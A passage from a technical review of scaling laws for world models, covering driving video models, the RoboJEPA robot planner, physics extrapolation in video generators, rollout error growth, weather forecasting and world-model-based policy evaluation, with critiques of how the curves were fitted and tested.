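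They then measured the average distance between the real car's path and the path in the generated video. Adding control reduced this distance from 4.90 to 3.92 metres for the 1.1-billion-parameter model and from 4.02 to 3.84 metres for the 9-billion-parameter model. The larger model predicted the car's path much better without control, but when given the path, both models followed it about equally well. An error of nearly four metres within 2.5 seconds is large, although some of it comes from estimating the paths. Two model sizes are too few to fit a scaling law, but these results give no sign that control improves as steadily as the loss.

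Bartoccioni and colleagues added a module to VaViM that learns to copy human drivers' paths, and tested it in a simulator that stages dangerous situations. Larger models and longer training brought the planned paths closer to those of human drivers, but collisions tended to increase in tests with oncoming cars. After the most training, the smallest model crashed in 50% of cases, up from 44% after the least training, and the two larger models crashed in 70% and 57%.

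The team suspects that the better-trained models stuck more rigidly to the expected path when they should have swerved. The module imitates drivers and does not use VaViM to compare possible futures, so this is a failure of the policy more than of the world model. The simulator's scores can also mislead, since a faulty model that left the road scored very well.

### The seven tests

| Test | GAIA-1 | VaViM | Besnier and colleagues |
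|---|---|---|---|
| Named loss, wide range | Cross-entropy; 1,000-fold range of sizes | Cross-entropy; two sizes | Flow-matching error; 700-fold range of sizes |
| Tuning at every size | Not described | Settings tuned on small models and transferred | Three learning rates and batch sizes; 9-billion run not tuned |
| Rival curves | Floor included, no other curve | Floor included, no other curve | Floor included, no other curve |
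| Larger run predicted | Yes, but error not published | Yes, off by 0.06%, from an ambiguous fit | Yes, 37% of the predicted improvement missing |
| Uncertainty | No ranges | No ranges | No ranges |
| New environments and encoders | Unseen roads; one tokenizer | One tokenizer | Unseen trips in the same countries; one encoder |
| Rollouts and plans | Examples only | Images improve, collisions tend to rise | Most video scores improve; no planning |

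Of the three studies, only the driving study by Besnier and colleagues publishes enough losses for outsiders to repeat the size fit. Its test trips come from the same mix of countries as its training trips, so the size law may not hold for a country absent from the training data. The team could check this by leaving one of the 28 countries out of training and fitting the law again to the losses on that country's trips.

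## Robots: models that predict features instead of pixels

The *Bleeding Edge* and driving studies fitted scaling laws to models that reproduce images, and neither used those models to plan. In October 2026, Zholus and colleagues, at Meta and the Mila institute in Montreal, published a scaling law for RoboJEPA, a family of latent world models that robots use to choose their actions. Prediction error fell smoothly as compute increased, in models of up to 8 billion parameters. How much further it can fall is uncertain, because two curves that agree over most of the tested range differ considerably beyond it.

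### How RoboJEPA works

JEPA stands for joint-embedding predictive architecture, a design LeCun proposed so that a model can ignore unpredictable detail. RoboJEPA's encoder, V-JEPA 2.1, divides a 240 × 320-pixel camera image into 300 patches and represents each patch as 1,664 numbers. The team kept the encoder frozen and trained only the predictor, a transformer that takes these features along with the robot's actions and the position of its arm and gripper. The predictor outputs all the features of the next frame at once.

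The loss is the average absolute error in the predicted normalized features, so a loss of 0.23 means that predictions miss by about 0.23 standard deviations on average. A model that makes a single prediction minimizes this loss by predicting the median of the possible outcomes. If the outcome is uncertain, even a perfect model has some error, which becomes part of the loss floor.

RoboJEPA's training data combines 23 public datasets from 12 types of robot. It contains 15,022 hours of video but only 6,692 hours of robot operation, because several cameras often filmed the same movement. More than half of the training clips come from one dataset, AgiBot World. Terver, Yang and colleagues (2025) worked at a much smaller scale in an earlier study of latent world models, *What drives success in physical planning with Joint-Embedding Predictive World Models?* They trained a predictor of about 229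 million parameters on 8,000 robot recordings, compared with the 2.9 million recordings in RoboJEPA's training data.

Zholus and colleagues trained predictors of eight sizes, from 22 million to 8 billion parameters, using 2 × 10¹⁹ to 9.5 × 10²² FLOPs. They held the learning rate constant for most of each run, then branched off at several points and lowered the rate to zero over a short final phase. Every measured loss therefore comes from a completed learning-rate schedule, which avoids the problem that Hoffmann and colleagues suspected in the 2020 language study.

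To measure the loss, the team gave the model a real observation and the actions the robot had actually taken, then let it predict nine steps from its own outputs. They averaged the error over the nine steps and about 1,024 recordings. This loss is closer to what a planner needs than the single-prediction losses most scaling studies measure. One test set came from DROID, a collection of recordings of a real Franka robot arm, and the other from RoboCasa, a kitchen simulator. The test scenes were not in the training data, but other scenes with the same robots were.

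### Four candidate curves

The team fitted four curves to 47 checkpoints of the models with up to 2 billion parameters, then compared the curves' predictions with 33 checkpoints of the models with 4 and 8 billion. Two of the candidates were the broken and unified laws, which allow bends:

| Curve | Fitted constants | Average error, real robot | Average error, simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power law with a floor | 3 | 0.0020 | 0.0037 |
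| Second-order power law | 4 | 0.0006 | 0.0014 |
| Broken power law, one break | 6 | 0.0010 | 0.0018 |
| Unified law | 19 | 0.0014 | 0.0057 |

The team chose the second-order power law, which had the smallest error on both sets:

L = E + A·C^(α − γ ln C)

Compared with an ordinary power law with a floor, this adds one constant, γ, which makes the exponent itself change with compute. To find the exponent at a given budget, subtract the floor and take logarithms:

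ln(L − E) = ln A + α·ln C − γ·(ln C)²

On logarithmic axes, the excess loss therefore follows a parabola instead of a straight line. Its slope is the derivative with respect to ln C:

local exponent = α − 2γ·ln C

For the real robot, α is 1.91 and γ is 0.02308. At 10²² FLOPs, ln C is 50.66, so the local exponent is 1.91 − 2 × 0.02308 × 50.66, or −0.43. Each tenfold increase in compute lowers the exponent by another 0.11, so each one cuts the excess loss by a larger fraction than the last.

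The second-order law can't hold at every scale. Below about 10¹⁸ FLOPs, its local exponent becomes positive, which would mean that more compute makes the model worse. The smallest run is well above that point, but the law evidently describes only the tested range.

### Two forecasts for the same robot

For the real robot, the ordinary power law has the constants E = 0.182, A = 108.8 and an exponent of −0.151. The second-order law has E = 0.218 and A = 7.96 × 10⁻¹⁹. Putting round budgets into both equations gives:

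| Training compute in FLOPs | Loss, ordinary power law | Loss, second-order law | Local exponent, second-order law |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁰ | 0.286 | 0.288 | −0.22 |
| 10²¹ | 0.255 | 0.256 | −0.32 |
| 10²² | 0.234 | 0.234 | −0.43 |
| 10²³ | 0.219 | 0.223 | −0.53 |
| 10²⁴ | 0.208 | 0.219 | −0.64 |

The last row is at about ten times the compute of the largest run. At that point, the second-order law is only 0.0014 above its floor and predicts almost no further improvement, while the ordinary law is still 0.026 above its floor. The second-order law has a steeper exponent but gives the more pessimistic forecast because its floor is much higher.

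Rounding doesn't explain the gap. The paper gives α to two decimals. At 10²² FLOPs, an α of 1.905 would give a second-order loss of 0.230 and an α of 1.915 would give 0.238, so the close agreement in that row is partly luck. At 10²⁴ FLOPs, the same rounding only moves the loss between 0.2190 and 0.2198, because so little excess loss remains.

The simulated kitchens show the same pattern. At 10²² FLOPs, the ordinary law gives 0.201 and the second-order law gives 0.203. At 10²⁴ FLOPs, they give 0.153 and 0.175. Their floors are 0.075 and 0.171, respectively.

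According to *Foundations of the Scaling Law* (2026), a forecast becomes less certain the further it extends beyond the fitted runs, because the exponent is uncertain, and estimating the floor adds more uncertainty. For RoboJEPA, the choice of curve adds still more. Without further evidence, a forecaster should treat 0.208 to 0.219 as a range for the real robot, though this range leaves out the uncertainty within each fit.

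### The large runs helped choose the curve

An average error of 0.0006 is impressive, even relative to the small improvement being predicted. Assuming the 2-billion-parameter model trained for as many steps as the largest one, the second-order law predicts a fall of about 0.005 between them, so the error is roughly an eighth of the predicted improvement. By the same calculation, the ordinary power law predicted a larger improvement, and its error was about a quarter of that prediction.

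Zholus and colleagues left out the 4- and 8-billion-parameter runs when they fitted the constants, but they then chose among the four curves by comparing errors on those runs, so the runs are not an independent test of the second-order law. The 33 checkpoints also come from only two model sizes, and a curve's errors on checkpoints from the same training run tend to be in the same direction.

The extrapolation was also short, since the 8-billion-parameter model uses only 3.8 times as much compute as the 2-billion one for the same number of steps. A stricter test, which needs no new training, would fit the curves to models with up to 300 million parameters, use the 1- and 2-billion models to choose among them, and only then compare the chosen curve's predictions with the results of the two largest models.

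### What could make the curve bend

*Beyond the Log-Linear Frontier* (2026) gives a theoretical reason to expect departures from simple power laws. If model size and data each contribute one power-law term to the loss, the best model size grows as a fixed power of compute. With several terms that have different exponents, that power changes as compute grows. The paper is about how to divide compute between model size and data, but a mixture of terms would also make the loss itself depart from a simple power law in compute.

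However, such a mixture would bend RoboJEPA's curve in the opposite direction from the second-order fit. The terms that fall fastest disappear first, so the excess loss should fall more and more slowly, but in the fit it falls faster and faster. A floor set too high would produce this acceleration, because subtracting too much from each loss makes the remainder shrink too quickly.

Fitting a more flexible curve can raise or lower the estimated loss floor. RoboJEPA's more flexible law raised it from 0.182 to 0.218. For language models, *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* lowered the estimated floor from 1.04 to 0.11 by adding a second term to a single power law, which had predicted too high a loss for the largest runs. The single law's exponent varied from 0.048 to 0.074 depending on which floors the fit allowed.

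Poor tuning is one possible cause of the bend. The team used the same peak learning rate for all eight sizes and did not search for better settings. The optimizer does scale the rate for different groups of parameters with µP, a scheme meant to let one setting work for networks of different widths. But if the largest models were still badly tuned, their losses would be too high and the curve would appear to level off early.

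How the team counted compute may matter more. They counted operations instead of using C = 6ND, but the totals appear to leave out the encoder. Each training step sends about 3.7 million image patches through a 2-billion-parameter encoder, which takes about 1.5 × 10¹⁶ FLOPs at two operations per parameter for each patch. The published total for a step of the 22-million-parameter model is 1.56 × 10¹⁵ FLOPs, about a tenth of that.

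Including the encoder would multiply the smallest model's compute by about ten and the largest model's by only 1.05. This would compress the lower end of the curve and make it steeper, so the exponent might be nearly constant after all. The 2020 language study had a similar problem when it left out the output layer. Leaving out the encoder is reasonable for a developer who computes the features once and stores them, but in RoboJEPA's training the encoder ran at every step.

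The fit of the broken power law also suggests that a simpler curve might be enough. For the real robot, the fitted break is at about 3 × 10¹⁹ FLOPs, close to the smallest run, so over most of the range the curve is almost an ordinary power law with a floor near 0.2. Refitting the ordinary law without the smallest runs would show whether the second-order term is needed.

### Planning in simulated kitchens

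In simulation, the planner starts with 1,024 random action sequences and uses the world model to predict where each one leads. It keeps the 20 whose predicted features are closest to the features of the goal image and draws new sequences similar to them. After 10 to 15 rounds, the robot carries out the first action of the best plan, looks again and makes a new plan.

The team tested this on four tasks in kitchens that were not in the training data:

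| Task | Steps planned ahead | Training compute at which the ability appeared |
|---|---|---|
| Move the gripper to a target | 1 | about 10²⁰ FLOPs |
| Do so while holding an object | 1 | about 3 × 10²⁰ FLOPs |
| Reach around a coffee machine | 5 | about 10²¹ FLOPs |
| Push a bag of flour towards a target | 5 | about 10²² FLOPs |

The order is plausible, since each task requires the model to understand more than the last. The exact thresholds are less meaningful because they depend on how each task was scored. Success at pushing only required the bag to move towards the target, and a stricter standard would probably have raised the threshold. On the other tasks, the score was the share of the distance covered.

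The curves fitted to these scores also describe only the better checkpoints. Before fitting, the team discarded results that fell too far below the running trend, using a cutoff that varied by task. This is a reasonable way to estimate the best achievable score, but a developer who trains a single model may do worse than the curve predicts.

The obstacle task was the most informative. The team first tried it with the models whose prediction error had closely followed the scaling law. More compute helped only slightly, and smaller models often beat larger ones. For example, the 300-million-parameter model scored higher than the one-billion-parameter model. A smooth scaling law for prediction error therefore did not guarantee that planning would improve predictably, even though the error was averaged over nine steps.

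During training, these models had predicted only two steps from their own outputs, but the planner needed five. After the team repeated the final phase of training with ten-step rollouts, scores rose clearly with compute. Models with fewer than 300 million parameters stayed at about 0.3, which means the gripper got stuck on the wrong side of the obstacle. Larger models learned to go around it, and performance levelled off at about 10²² FLOPs.

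Zholus and colleagues credit the longer rollouts for the improvement, but the new phase also included images with twice the height and width, so the experiment can't separate the two effects. The longer rollouts are the more likely cause because the planner used small images on this task. For the largest model, the new phase took 5,000 steps and about 5 × 10²¹ FLOPs, only roughly 5% of its earlier training.

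### How close RoboJEPA is to its floor

The second-order and broken power laws give nearly the same floors, about 0.2 for the real robot and 0.17 for the simulation. Zholus and colleagues conclude that RoboJEPA is close to saturation with its current data and training. They expect further progress to depend more on varied new recordings than on larger models.

That conclusion depends on which curve is used. At the largest run's compute, the excess loss is about 0.005 under the second-order law but 0.037 under the ordinary power law. The unified law predicted the results of the large real-robot models better than the ordinary law did, and its floor is only 0.098. Two of the curves agree, but they were fitted to the same runs, so their agreement is weak evidence that the floor is real.

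The longer rollouts provide better evidence. Above roughly 5 × 10²⁰ to 10²¹ FLOPs, they gave a lower prediction error for the same compute. They also lowered the fitted floor without any new recordings, so at least part of the original floor came from the training method rather than the data.

The models may still have been short of data. The paper describes the runs as a single pass through the data in one place and as several passes in another, and the batch size suggests several. Each step used 768 clips of 16 frames. At five frames per second, the model's rate on the real robot, the 300,000 steps of the largest model's main training phase cover about 205,000 hours of video, nearly 14 times the whole collection.

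About 200 passes over the data did little harm in the driving study, but those models received fresh noise on each pass, which RoboJEPA doesn't. RoboJEPA is instead trained on random crops of the images and, for some robots, several descriptions of the same action, such as joint angles and gripper positions. Nobody has measured how many passes such a model can be trained for before they do harm. Training on half the recordings with the same compute would test this directly.

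### Results on a real arm

The team also tested all eight sizes on a real Franka arm, using the checkpoint with the most compute for each. The robot had to grasp an object, lift it and hold it until the end of the attempt, or move it to a new place. It received only an image of the final state. The success rates were:

| Parameters | Grasp | Lift | Pick and place | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
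| 22 million | 30% | 2% | 17% | 16% |
| 50 million | 30% | 8% | 13% | 17% |
| 100 million | 27% | 20% | 10% | 19% |
| 300 million | 37% | 18% | 17% | 24% |
| 1 billion | 50% | 24% | 10% | 28% |
| 2 billion | 43% | 40% | 31% | 38% |
| 4 billion | 60% | 30% | 21% | 37% |
| 8 billion | 67% | 50% | 27% | 48% |

Grasping and lifting clearly improve with model size. Smaller models often opened the gripper by accident and dropped the object, while those with at least 2 billion parameters kept the gripper closed. Larger models also recovered better from a bad approach.

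The evidence for pick and place is weak. The paper reports 30 attempts per model and task, so the 10 percentage point difference between the smallest and largest models has a standard error of about 11 points. The lifting rates are all multiples of 2%, however, which suggests 50 attempts for that task. Models of neighbouring sizes are hard to rank on any task.

Eight model sizes are enough to check whether the ratio of failures to successes follows a power law, as it did for the game CoinRun. For grasping, the best fit has the ratio falling as N^(−0.26), where N is the number of parameters, so a model ten times as large has about 45% fewer failures per success. All eight results lie within about one standard error of this line, which is encouraging, but with so few attempts many other curves would fit as closely. The larger models also had more training compute, so the exponent doesn't isolate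 the effect of size.

Zholus and colleagues describe prediction error as a reliable substitute for tests on a real robot. It can be used to tell which models are much better at grasping and lifting. But it can't yet replace a test on a new task, because pick and place improved very little while prediction error kept falling.

The team also ran two policies that follow written instructions. The better one at pick and place, π₀.₅, succeeded in 53% of attempts, twice as often as the largest RoboJEPA model, but it failed every time at lifting and holding the object. The team suspects that the word "lift" was rare in its training data. The policies had extra training on DROID and received text instead of an image, so the comparison is weak evidence about whether world models or policies scale better.

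### Dependence on the encoder

The project began with V-JEPA 2, an older encoder that Assran, Bardes and colleagues (2025) had trained on internet-scale video and combined with a small set of robot recordings to plan movements. With this encoder, the predictor often collapsed above a certain size, and adding data could make training unstable or cause it to fail, so there was no smooth curve to fit.

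Zholus and colleagues suggest an explanation based on published tests of the two encoders. The encoders are almost equally good at recognizing what an image or video shows. V-JEPA 2 correctly classifies 85.1% of a standard set of photographs, and V-JEPA 2.1 classifies 85.5%. But V-JEPA 2.1 is far better at tasks that need information about each part of an image. It scores 47.9 at labelling the regions of a scene, compared with 24.4 for V-JEPA 2, and its error in estimating depth is less than half as large.

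On a test of intuitive physics, in which a model has to detect impossible events, the older encoder scored 66.0% and the newer one 58.8%. The team therefore thinks that detailed local features matter more for scaling a robot world model than the physical understanding already present in the encoder. This makes sense, because the predictor has to forecast the positions of a gripper and a cup and can learn the physics from the robot's recordings.

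The explanation is still a guess, because the comparison covers only two encoders, the newer one has twice as many parameters, and its training also differed in other ways. Part of the instability may also have come from the predictor. The team found that normalizing one step of the attention calculation was particularly important for stable training at large scale. The older V-JEPA 2 planner did not use this normalization, and the paper doesn't make clear whether the failed runs did.

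The scaling law describes predictors trained on V-JEPA 2.1's features. Whatever the cause of the result, a developer using another encoder can't assume that any scaling law will hold.

Training the encoder together with the predictor would make the loss even harder to interpret, because the features would change during training. *LeWAM* (Balestriero, 2026) trains them together and constrains the features to follow a bell-shaped distribution. Its success rate on tasks involving contact with objects was 89.7%, compared with 28.6% for earlier JEPA planners. LeWAM also learns to propose actions, so the gain doesn't come from the encoder alone. Still, the result suggests that a frozen encoder may limit planning in a way that a scaling law for the predictor can't show.

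### The seven tests

| Test | RoboJEPA |
|---|---|
| Named loss, wide range | Feature error over nine steps; nearly 5,000-fold range of compute, apparently without the encoder |
| Tuning at every size | Same peak learning rate for all sizes, no search |
| Rival curves | Four compared |
| Larger run predicted | Small error at 4 and 8 billion parameters, but these runs also decided the choice of curve |
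| Uncertainty | No ranges; floor for the real robot depends heavily on the curve |
| New environments and encoders | Unseen scenes, real and simulated; no unseen robots; training unstable with the older encoder |
| Rollouts and plans | Planning improves with compute in simulation, on one task only after training on longer rollouts; mixed results on the real arm |

RoboJEPA handles rival curves and planning better than the game and driving studies do. Its main weaknesses are its choice of curve and its lack of uncertainty ranges. The team has released the checkpoints and training code, so outsiders can remeasure the losses, add the encoder's compute and repeat the fits. Testing the law on an unfamiliar robot would take more work, because the whole series would have to be retrained without one of the 12 robot types.

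## Whether lower prediction error brings correct physics and better plans

A model can predict better on average without learning how the world works. It may only reproduce common situations more accurately, then fail when a ball moves faster than any in its training videos or a planner tries an unusual action. A scaling law for the loss doesn't show whether a model will fail in such cases, because researchers usually measure the loss on data much like the training data.

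### Simulated balls outside the training range

Kang, Yue and colleagues (2024), in *How Far is Video Generation from World Model*, tested the objection on simulated videos whose physical laws they knew exactly. Each video showed a ball moving at constant speed, two balls colliding, or a ball falling while it moved sideways. The team trained video diffusion models from scratch, with 22 to 310 million parameters, on 30,000 to 3 million videos. Each model received the first three frames of a video, which show how fast the balls are moving, and generated the rest. The team measured the balls' speeds in the generated frames.

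Within the training range of speeds and sizes, larger models and more data both reduced the error. For constant motion, it fell from 0.022 with the smallest model and dataset to 0.012 with the largest. The simulator's own videos have an error of 0.010 by the same measure, so scaling removed about five sixths of the error above that level. Outside the training range, the largest model's error was 0.427, about 36 times as high, and scaling had no consistent effect. A 90-million-parameter model had errors of 0.433, 0.328 and 0.358 as its training data grew a hundredfold, and a 456-million-parameter model did no better.

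A second experiment tested new combinations of familiar objects. Each scene contained a red ball and four of eight types of object, such as bars and jars, which fell and collided. Of the 70 possible combinations, the team kept 10 for testing and trained on up to 60. People then marked the generated videos that looked physically impossible:

| Parameters | Combinations in training | Impossible videos, familiar combinations | Impossible videos, new combinations |
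|---|---|---|---|
| 456 million | 6 | 3% | 67% |
| 456 million | 30 | 3% | 18% |
| 456 million | 60 | 2% | 10% |
| 90 million | 60 | 3% | 24% |

The first three results for new combinations lie close to a power law with an exponent of about 0.83, but three points are too few to establish one. The number of videos grew along with the number of combinations, but variety is the more likely cause of the improvement because the results on familiar combinations hardly changed. In the last two rows, which matter most for the objection, the two models look almost equally good on familiar combinations, but the smaller one fails more than twice as often on new ones.

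Outside their training range, the models seemed to copy the most similar training example. When Kang and colleagues trained a model only on very slow and very fast balls, it tended to speed up or slow down balls of medium speed. Another model, trained on videos of red balls and blue squares, turned a blue ball into a square. Shapes changed in this way in all 1,400 tests.

### Pretrained models and a swinging lamp

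Those models were trained only on a few simulated shapes. In *Physical Laws without Physics Loss?*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) instead fine-tuned six video generators that had been pretrained on large video collections. They used 5,206 simulated videos of a lamp hanging from a ceiling during an earthquake, and the usual diffusion loss with no physics term.

A pendulum takes longer to complete wide swings than narrow ones, 7.1% longer at 60° than at 10°. This effect accounts for only 0.74% of the squared movement in the training videos, so a model could fail to reproduce it with little increase in its loss. Yet five of the six models reproduced it when given two seconds of earlier motion.

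The best model, Wan2.2, also extrapolated beyond the pendulums in its training data, which were 0.81 to 1.51 metres long. When tested on lengths of 0.70 and 1.76 metres, it generated swings that implied a pendulum length with a median error of 6.3%. Copying the nearest training example would have given an error of 14% to 17%.

For comparison, Li and colleagues trained two small models from scratch on the same videos. Their error on validation videos was about half of Wan's, but they extrapolated to new lengths in only 14 to 18 of 36 tests, while Wan did so in all 36. When shown three lamps, the small models merged them into one. Loss on familiar data is therefore a poor way to compare models with different training histories, even if it works within one series of models.

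The pretrained models still made large mistakes. Given only a single frame of a lamp released from 60°, one model generated a video in which the lamp hung motionless. A version of Wan trained on a rocking block reproduced less than a third of the speed that the block loses when it hits the floor. Other studies find that video models lose track of a scene's physical state. *Motion Without State* (2026) tested nine generators on scenes with three contacts in a row. Open models never produced the exact sequence of contacts, and closed models did so in 12% to 24% of videos. In *Apple-π* (2026), models did worse when one physical process started from the result of another.

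Models are also weak at predicting rare events. In *Dreaming in Distribution*, Peddi, Shanmugam and colleagues (2026) collected 1,487 real videos of accidents and cut each at the moment when the accident became unavoidable. Without a text description of what was about to go wrong, the models tended to continue the videos with a routine action. This would be expected if models learn frequent patterns first. Because such events are rare, failing to predict them barely raises the average loss.

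### Scores on Physics-IQ

*Do Generative Video Models Understand Physical Principles?* (Motamed, Culp and colleagues, 2026) introduced Physics-IQ, a test that uses real recordings of 66 experiments with solids, fluids, heat, light and magnets. A model generates the five seconds after a given starting point, and a program compares where, when and how strongly things move with the real recording. The team filmed every experiment twice, and a model gets a full score if its video matches the first take as closely as the second take does. The team found little relation between how realistic a model's videos look and how well those videos follow physics.

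*Physics-IQ Verified* (Rädsch, Asano and colleagues, 2026) corrected 57.6% of the samples in the Physics-IQ test to fix problems such as unclear instructions or irrelevant movements in the recordings. The corrections changed the ranking of six models considerably, so small differences between scores on the original test mean little.

The newest scores on the corrected test, from November 2026, are about half the maximum. *K2V* (2026) reports 55.0 for its own system, 51.1 for FLUX 3 and 50.0 for Odyssey 3 Pro. The leading system combines video prediction with a separate planner. The planner works out the scene at chosen moments, and a 14-billion-parameter video model fills in the motion between them.

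The effect of scale is hard to judge from these scores because the models come from different developers and differ in much more than size. On part of the corrected test, *MotionCore* (2026) lists 39.4 for a model with 33 billion parameters and 12 to 31 for models with 2 to 8 billion. Adding a component that simulates rigid objects raised the score of a 1.3-billion-parameter model from 20.1 to 30.3, about as much as the difference in score between the 8- and 33-billion-parameter models.

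Scores can also rise without better physics. *What One Sample Cannot See* (2026) examines why diffusion models can do better on physics tests when they remove the noise in fewer steps. One likely reason is that with few steps, a model stays closer to the average of the possible outcomes, and a random draw from those outcomes has twice the expected squared error of their average. In the lamp experiment, the squared error was 1.1 to 1.5 times the unavoidable minimum with one to three steps, and 2.0 to 2.4 times with four or more.

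Kang and colleagues' result therefore still holds for models trained from scratch on a narrow range of data. Their broader conclusion, that video models copy cases instead of learning rules, is too strong for pretrained models. But the lamp study did not compare different sizes of the same model, so it doesn't show that further scaling would improve extrapolation.

### How errors build up in a rollout

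Even a model that has learned the right laws makes small errors, and a planner needs predictions many steps ahead. Suppose each step adds an error ε and multiplies the error already present by λ. Starting from a correct observation, the error is ε after one step and ε + λε after two. After H steps it is

e = ε(1 + λ + λ² + … + λ^(H−1)) = ε(λ^H − 1)/(λ − 1)

If a planner can tolerate an error of T, solving for H gives the usable horizon:

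H = ln(1 + T(λ − 1)/ε) / ln λ

With T set to 1, the horizon in steps is:

| Error per step, ε | λ = 1.1 | λ = 1.05 | λ = 1 | λ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 25 | 37 | 100 | unlimited |
| 0.005 | 32 | 49 | 200 | unlimited |
| 0.0025 | 39 | 62 | 400 | unlimited |
| 0.00125 | 46 | 76 | 800 | unlimited |

With λ = 1.1, halving the per-step error adds about seven steps to the horizon, however long it already is. If ε falls as a power law in compute, C^(−a), the horizon grows by a·ln(10)/ln(λ) steps for every tenfold increase in compute. An exponent of 0.154, as in the driving study's compute law, would add fewer than four steps. If the loss is based on squared error, the exponent for the error is half that of the loss, so the gain would be about two steps.

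Errors build up much more slowly if λ is at or below 1, which depends on both the system and the model. Friction and damping push λ below 1, because two slightly different starting positions lead to the same resting state. The total error then never exceeds ε/(1 − λ). If earlier errors neither grow nor shrink, λ is 1 and the total is ε·H, or less if errors in different directions partly cancel. The lamp is close to this case, since damping multiplies an earlier error by 0.96 to 0.98 in each two-second window, and the measured error grew almost linearly over six windows.

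Developers can lower λ by training a model on its own rollouts, which is probably why RoboJEPA learned to plan around an obstacle. They can also keep H small by replanning after every action, as RoboJEPA's planner does. But in an unstable system, such as a pole balanced on its end, small differences grow, so a model with λ below 1 would be wrong.

### Weather: different laws for different variables

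The formula assumes that λ is the same for every part of the prediction and at every step. *Towards Scaling Law Analysis For Spatiotemporal Weather Data* (Kiefer, Balaprakash and Wang, 2026) shows that this can be far from true. The study used the model design and compute budgets from the weather study by Subramanian and colleagues, but measured errors in rollouts of up to 240 hours, or 40 steps. The models predict 71 variables, including temperature, wind and humidity at different heights.

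At a lead time of six hours, a power law in compute fitted the error over all variables almost perfectly. At longer lead times, the exponent moved steadily closer to zero, so the same increase in compute reduced the error by a smaller share. The fit was also worse, particularly around 190 to 200 hours.

The simple formula predicts the same exponent at every lead time, because the final error is proportional to ε for a given H and λ. One likely explanation for the discrepancy is that errors stop growing once a forecast is little better than a guess, so extra compute reduces them less. Another is that the fastest-growing errors are the ones that compute reduces least.

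Error grew very differently across variables. For many, it grew fastest on the first day, but for geopotential, which describes the height of pressure levels, growth sped up for days before it slowed. The power law in data broke down for north–south wind near the ground after about 180 hours, although the overall law still appeared to hold. Laws in model size held up better across variables than laws in compute.

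Kiefer and colleagues fitted straight lines without a floor, so the exact exponents are doubtful, but the differences between variables are too large to dismiss. Similarly, a robot world model's average feature error might follow a smooth law while its error in the position of a cup, which the planner relies on, follows a different law or none.

### Hallucination and missing data

In *Hallucination in World Models is Predictable and Preventable*, Hansen and Wang (2026) studied rollouts that look convincing but differ from what would really happen. They trained a world model with 350 million parameters on 200 simulated tasks, from walking to arcade games, and found three kinds of failure. The tokenizer may misrepresent the scene before prediction begins, for example by replacing an unfamiliar maze with a familiar one. The model may ignore the action. The rollout may also drift into impossible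 events, such as a ball jumping back into play.

These failures occurred mostly in situations with little training data, and three signals predicted them without using the true outcome. The first measures how much a predicted frame changes when the tokenizer decodes and re-encodes it, the second how much the prediction shifts during denoising, and the third how much predictions from different random noise differ. Each had a rank correlation of about 0.8 in magnitude with rollout quality. A planner could use such signals to avoid plans whose outcomes the model can't predict reliably.

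The team then adapted the model to 10 new tasks, with 50 recordings per task from different sources. They measured how much closer its rollouts came to the real video than simply repeating the last frame, in decibels, and how well a planner performed with the model:

| Source of new recordings | Rollout quality | Planning score |
|---|---|---|
| None | −12.5 | 0.28 |
| Robot doing nothing | +0.7 | 0.16 |
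| Random actions | +2.7 | 0.23 |
| Expert program | +2.8 | 0.36 |
| Exploration guided by the first signal | +3.0 | 0.33 |
| Human play | +3.9 | 0.36 |
| All sources | +4.0 | 0.39 |

Acting at random without a model scores 0.12. The first three rows support the objection. Recordings of random actions improved the rollouts by 15 decibels but made planning worse, probably because they contain few of the situations that lead to success. Human play gave better rollouts than the expert program, but the same planning score. Among the six adapted models, though, those with better rollouts mostly had better planning scores. Each planning score averages only three attempts per task, so small differences may be due to chance.

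Hansen and Wang conclude that hallucination is mainly a problem of data coverage, not model size. Better coverage helped in their experiments. For example, sampling all tasks equally during training, instead of favouring those with the most footage, improved rollouts by 0.9 decibels. But they trained only one size of model, so they can't say how much a larger one would have helped.

### Simulated and real robot evaluations

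A world model can also help compare policies, which is easier than planning. The humanoid robot maker 1X describes this use in its progress report *1X World Model*. The model receives a few camera frames and the actions a policy would take, generates four seconds of video, and predicts whether the attempt will succeed. By comparison, testing a policy properly in real homes takes days to weeks.

More data made these predictions more accurate. For a task of moving objects between shelves, the model was right 63% of the time when trained only on that task, and 71% when the company added a larger set of recordings from another task. Guessing would be right 50% of the time.

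According to 1X, a model that is right 70% of the time can pick the better of two policies 90% of the time if their real success rates differ by 15 percentage points. This is plausible because errors on single attempts average out. If the model misjudges successes and failures equally often, a true success rate p appears as 0.7p + 0.3(1 − p), or 0.3 + 0.4p. The 15-point gap then shrinks to 6 points, and about 230 simulated attempts per policy are enough to pick the better one 90% of the time.

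The calculation fails if the model overestimates one policy's success more than the other's. This is a risk because 1X found that, without examples of failure in its training data, its model predicted success too often. Objects in the model's videos moved to where the robot could grasp them more easily. Training on failures helped most when they came from the robots' own policies rather than being staged by human operators. The model was also less accurate with unfamiliar objects, and its errors accumulated with each step when the robot walked.

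In the company's tests on real robots, policies that scored clearly higher in simulation usually did better, but often by a larger or smaller margin than in simulation. The published comparisons cover few policies and come from the company that built the model. They support using a world model to choose which policies to test on real robots, but not to replace those tests.

### The best case for loss

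The strongest argument for using loss as a proxy comes from what cross-entropy measures. If a model gives a probability to every possible future, its excess loss shows how far those probabilities are from the true ones. Pinsker's inequality, a result from information theory, turns this into a guarantee. For any event, such as a cup falling over, the predicted and true probabilities differ on average by at most

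√(k/2)

where k is the excess loss in nats, added up over the whole predicted future. If k is 0.02, the average difference is at most 10 percentage points. Physics is no exception, so a model can't have almost no excess loss and still often get collisions wrong in the kinds of situation on which researchers measured the loss.

The guarantee also makes long rollouts less of a problem. The excess losses of successive frames add rather than multiply, so halving the excess per frame doubles the number of frames that the same guarantee covers. In an unstable system, it may be that no single rollout matches what happens, but the model can still give the right probabilities.

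Current video models are far from such a guarantee. Under the scaling law fitted in 2020, a billion-parameter model has about 22 nats of excess loss per frame, and the limit of 10 percentage points would require a thousandth of that, even for one frame. Most of that excess may concern texture that a planner can ignore, so the models could be more useful than the guarantee implies. Experiments can test whether they are. In the *Bleeding Edge* study, video quality followed the loss closely, and RoboJEPA's planning mostly improved as its prediction error fell.

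The guarantee also covers only situations and actions like those in the test recordings, and a planner may choose different actions and reach different situations. Developers can narrow this gap by running the planner, recording what happens, and measuring the loss on those recordings. A scaling law for that loss would be much more informative about planning than one for loss on ordinary footage.

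## Forecasting with these laws: how far data and compute can grow

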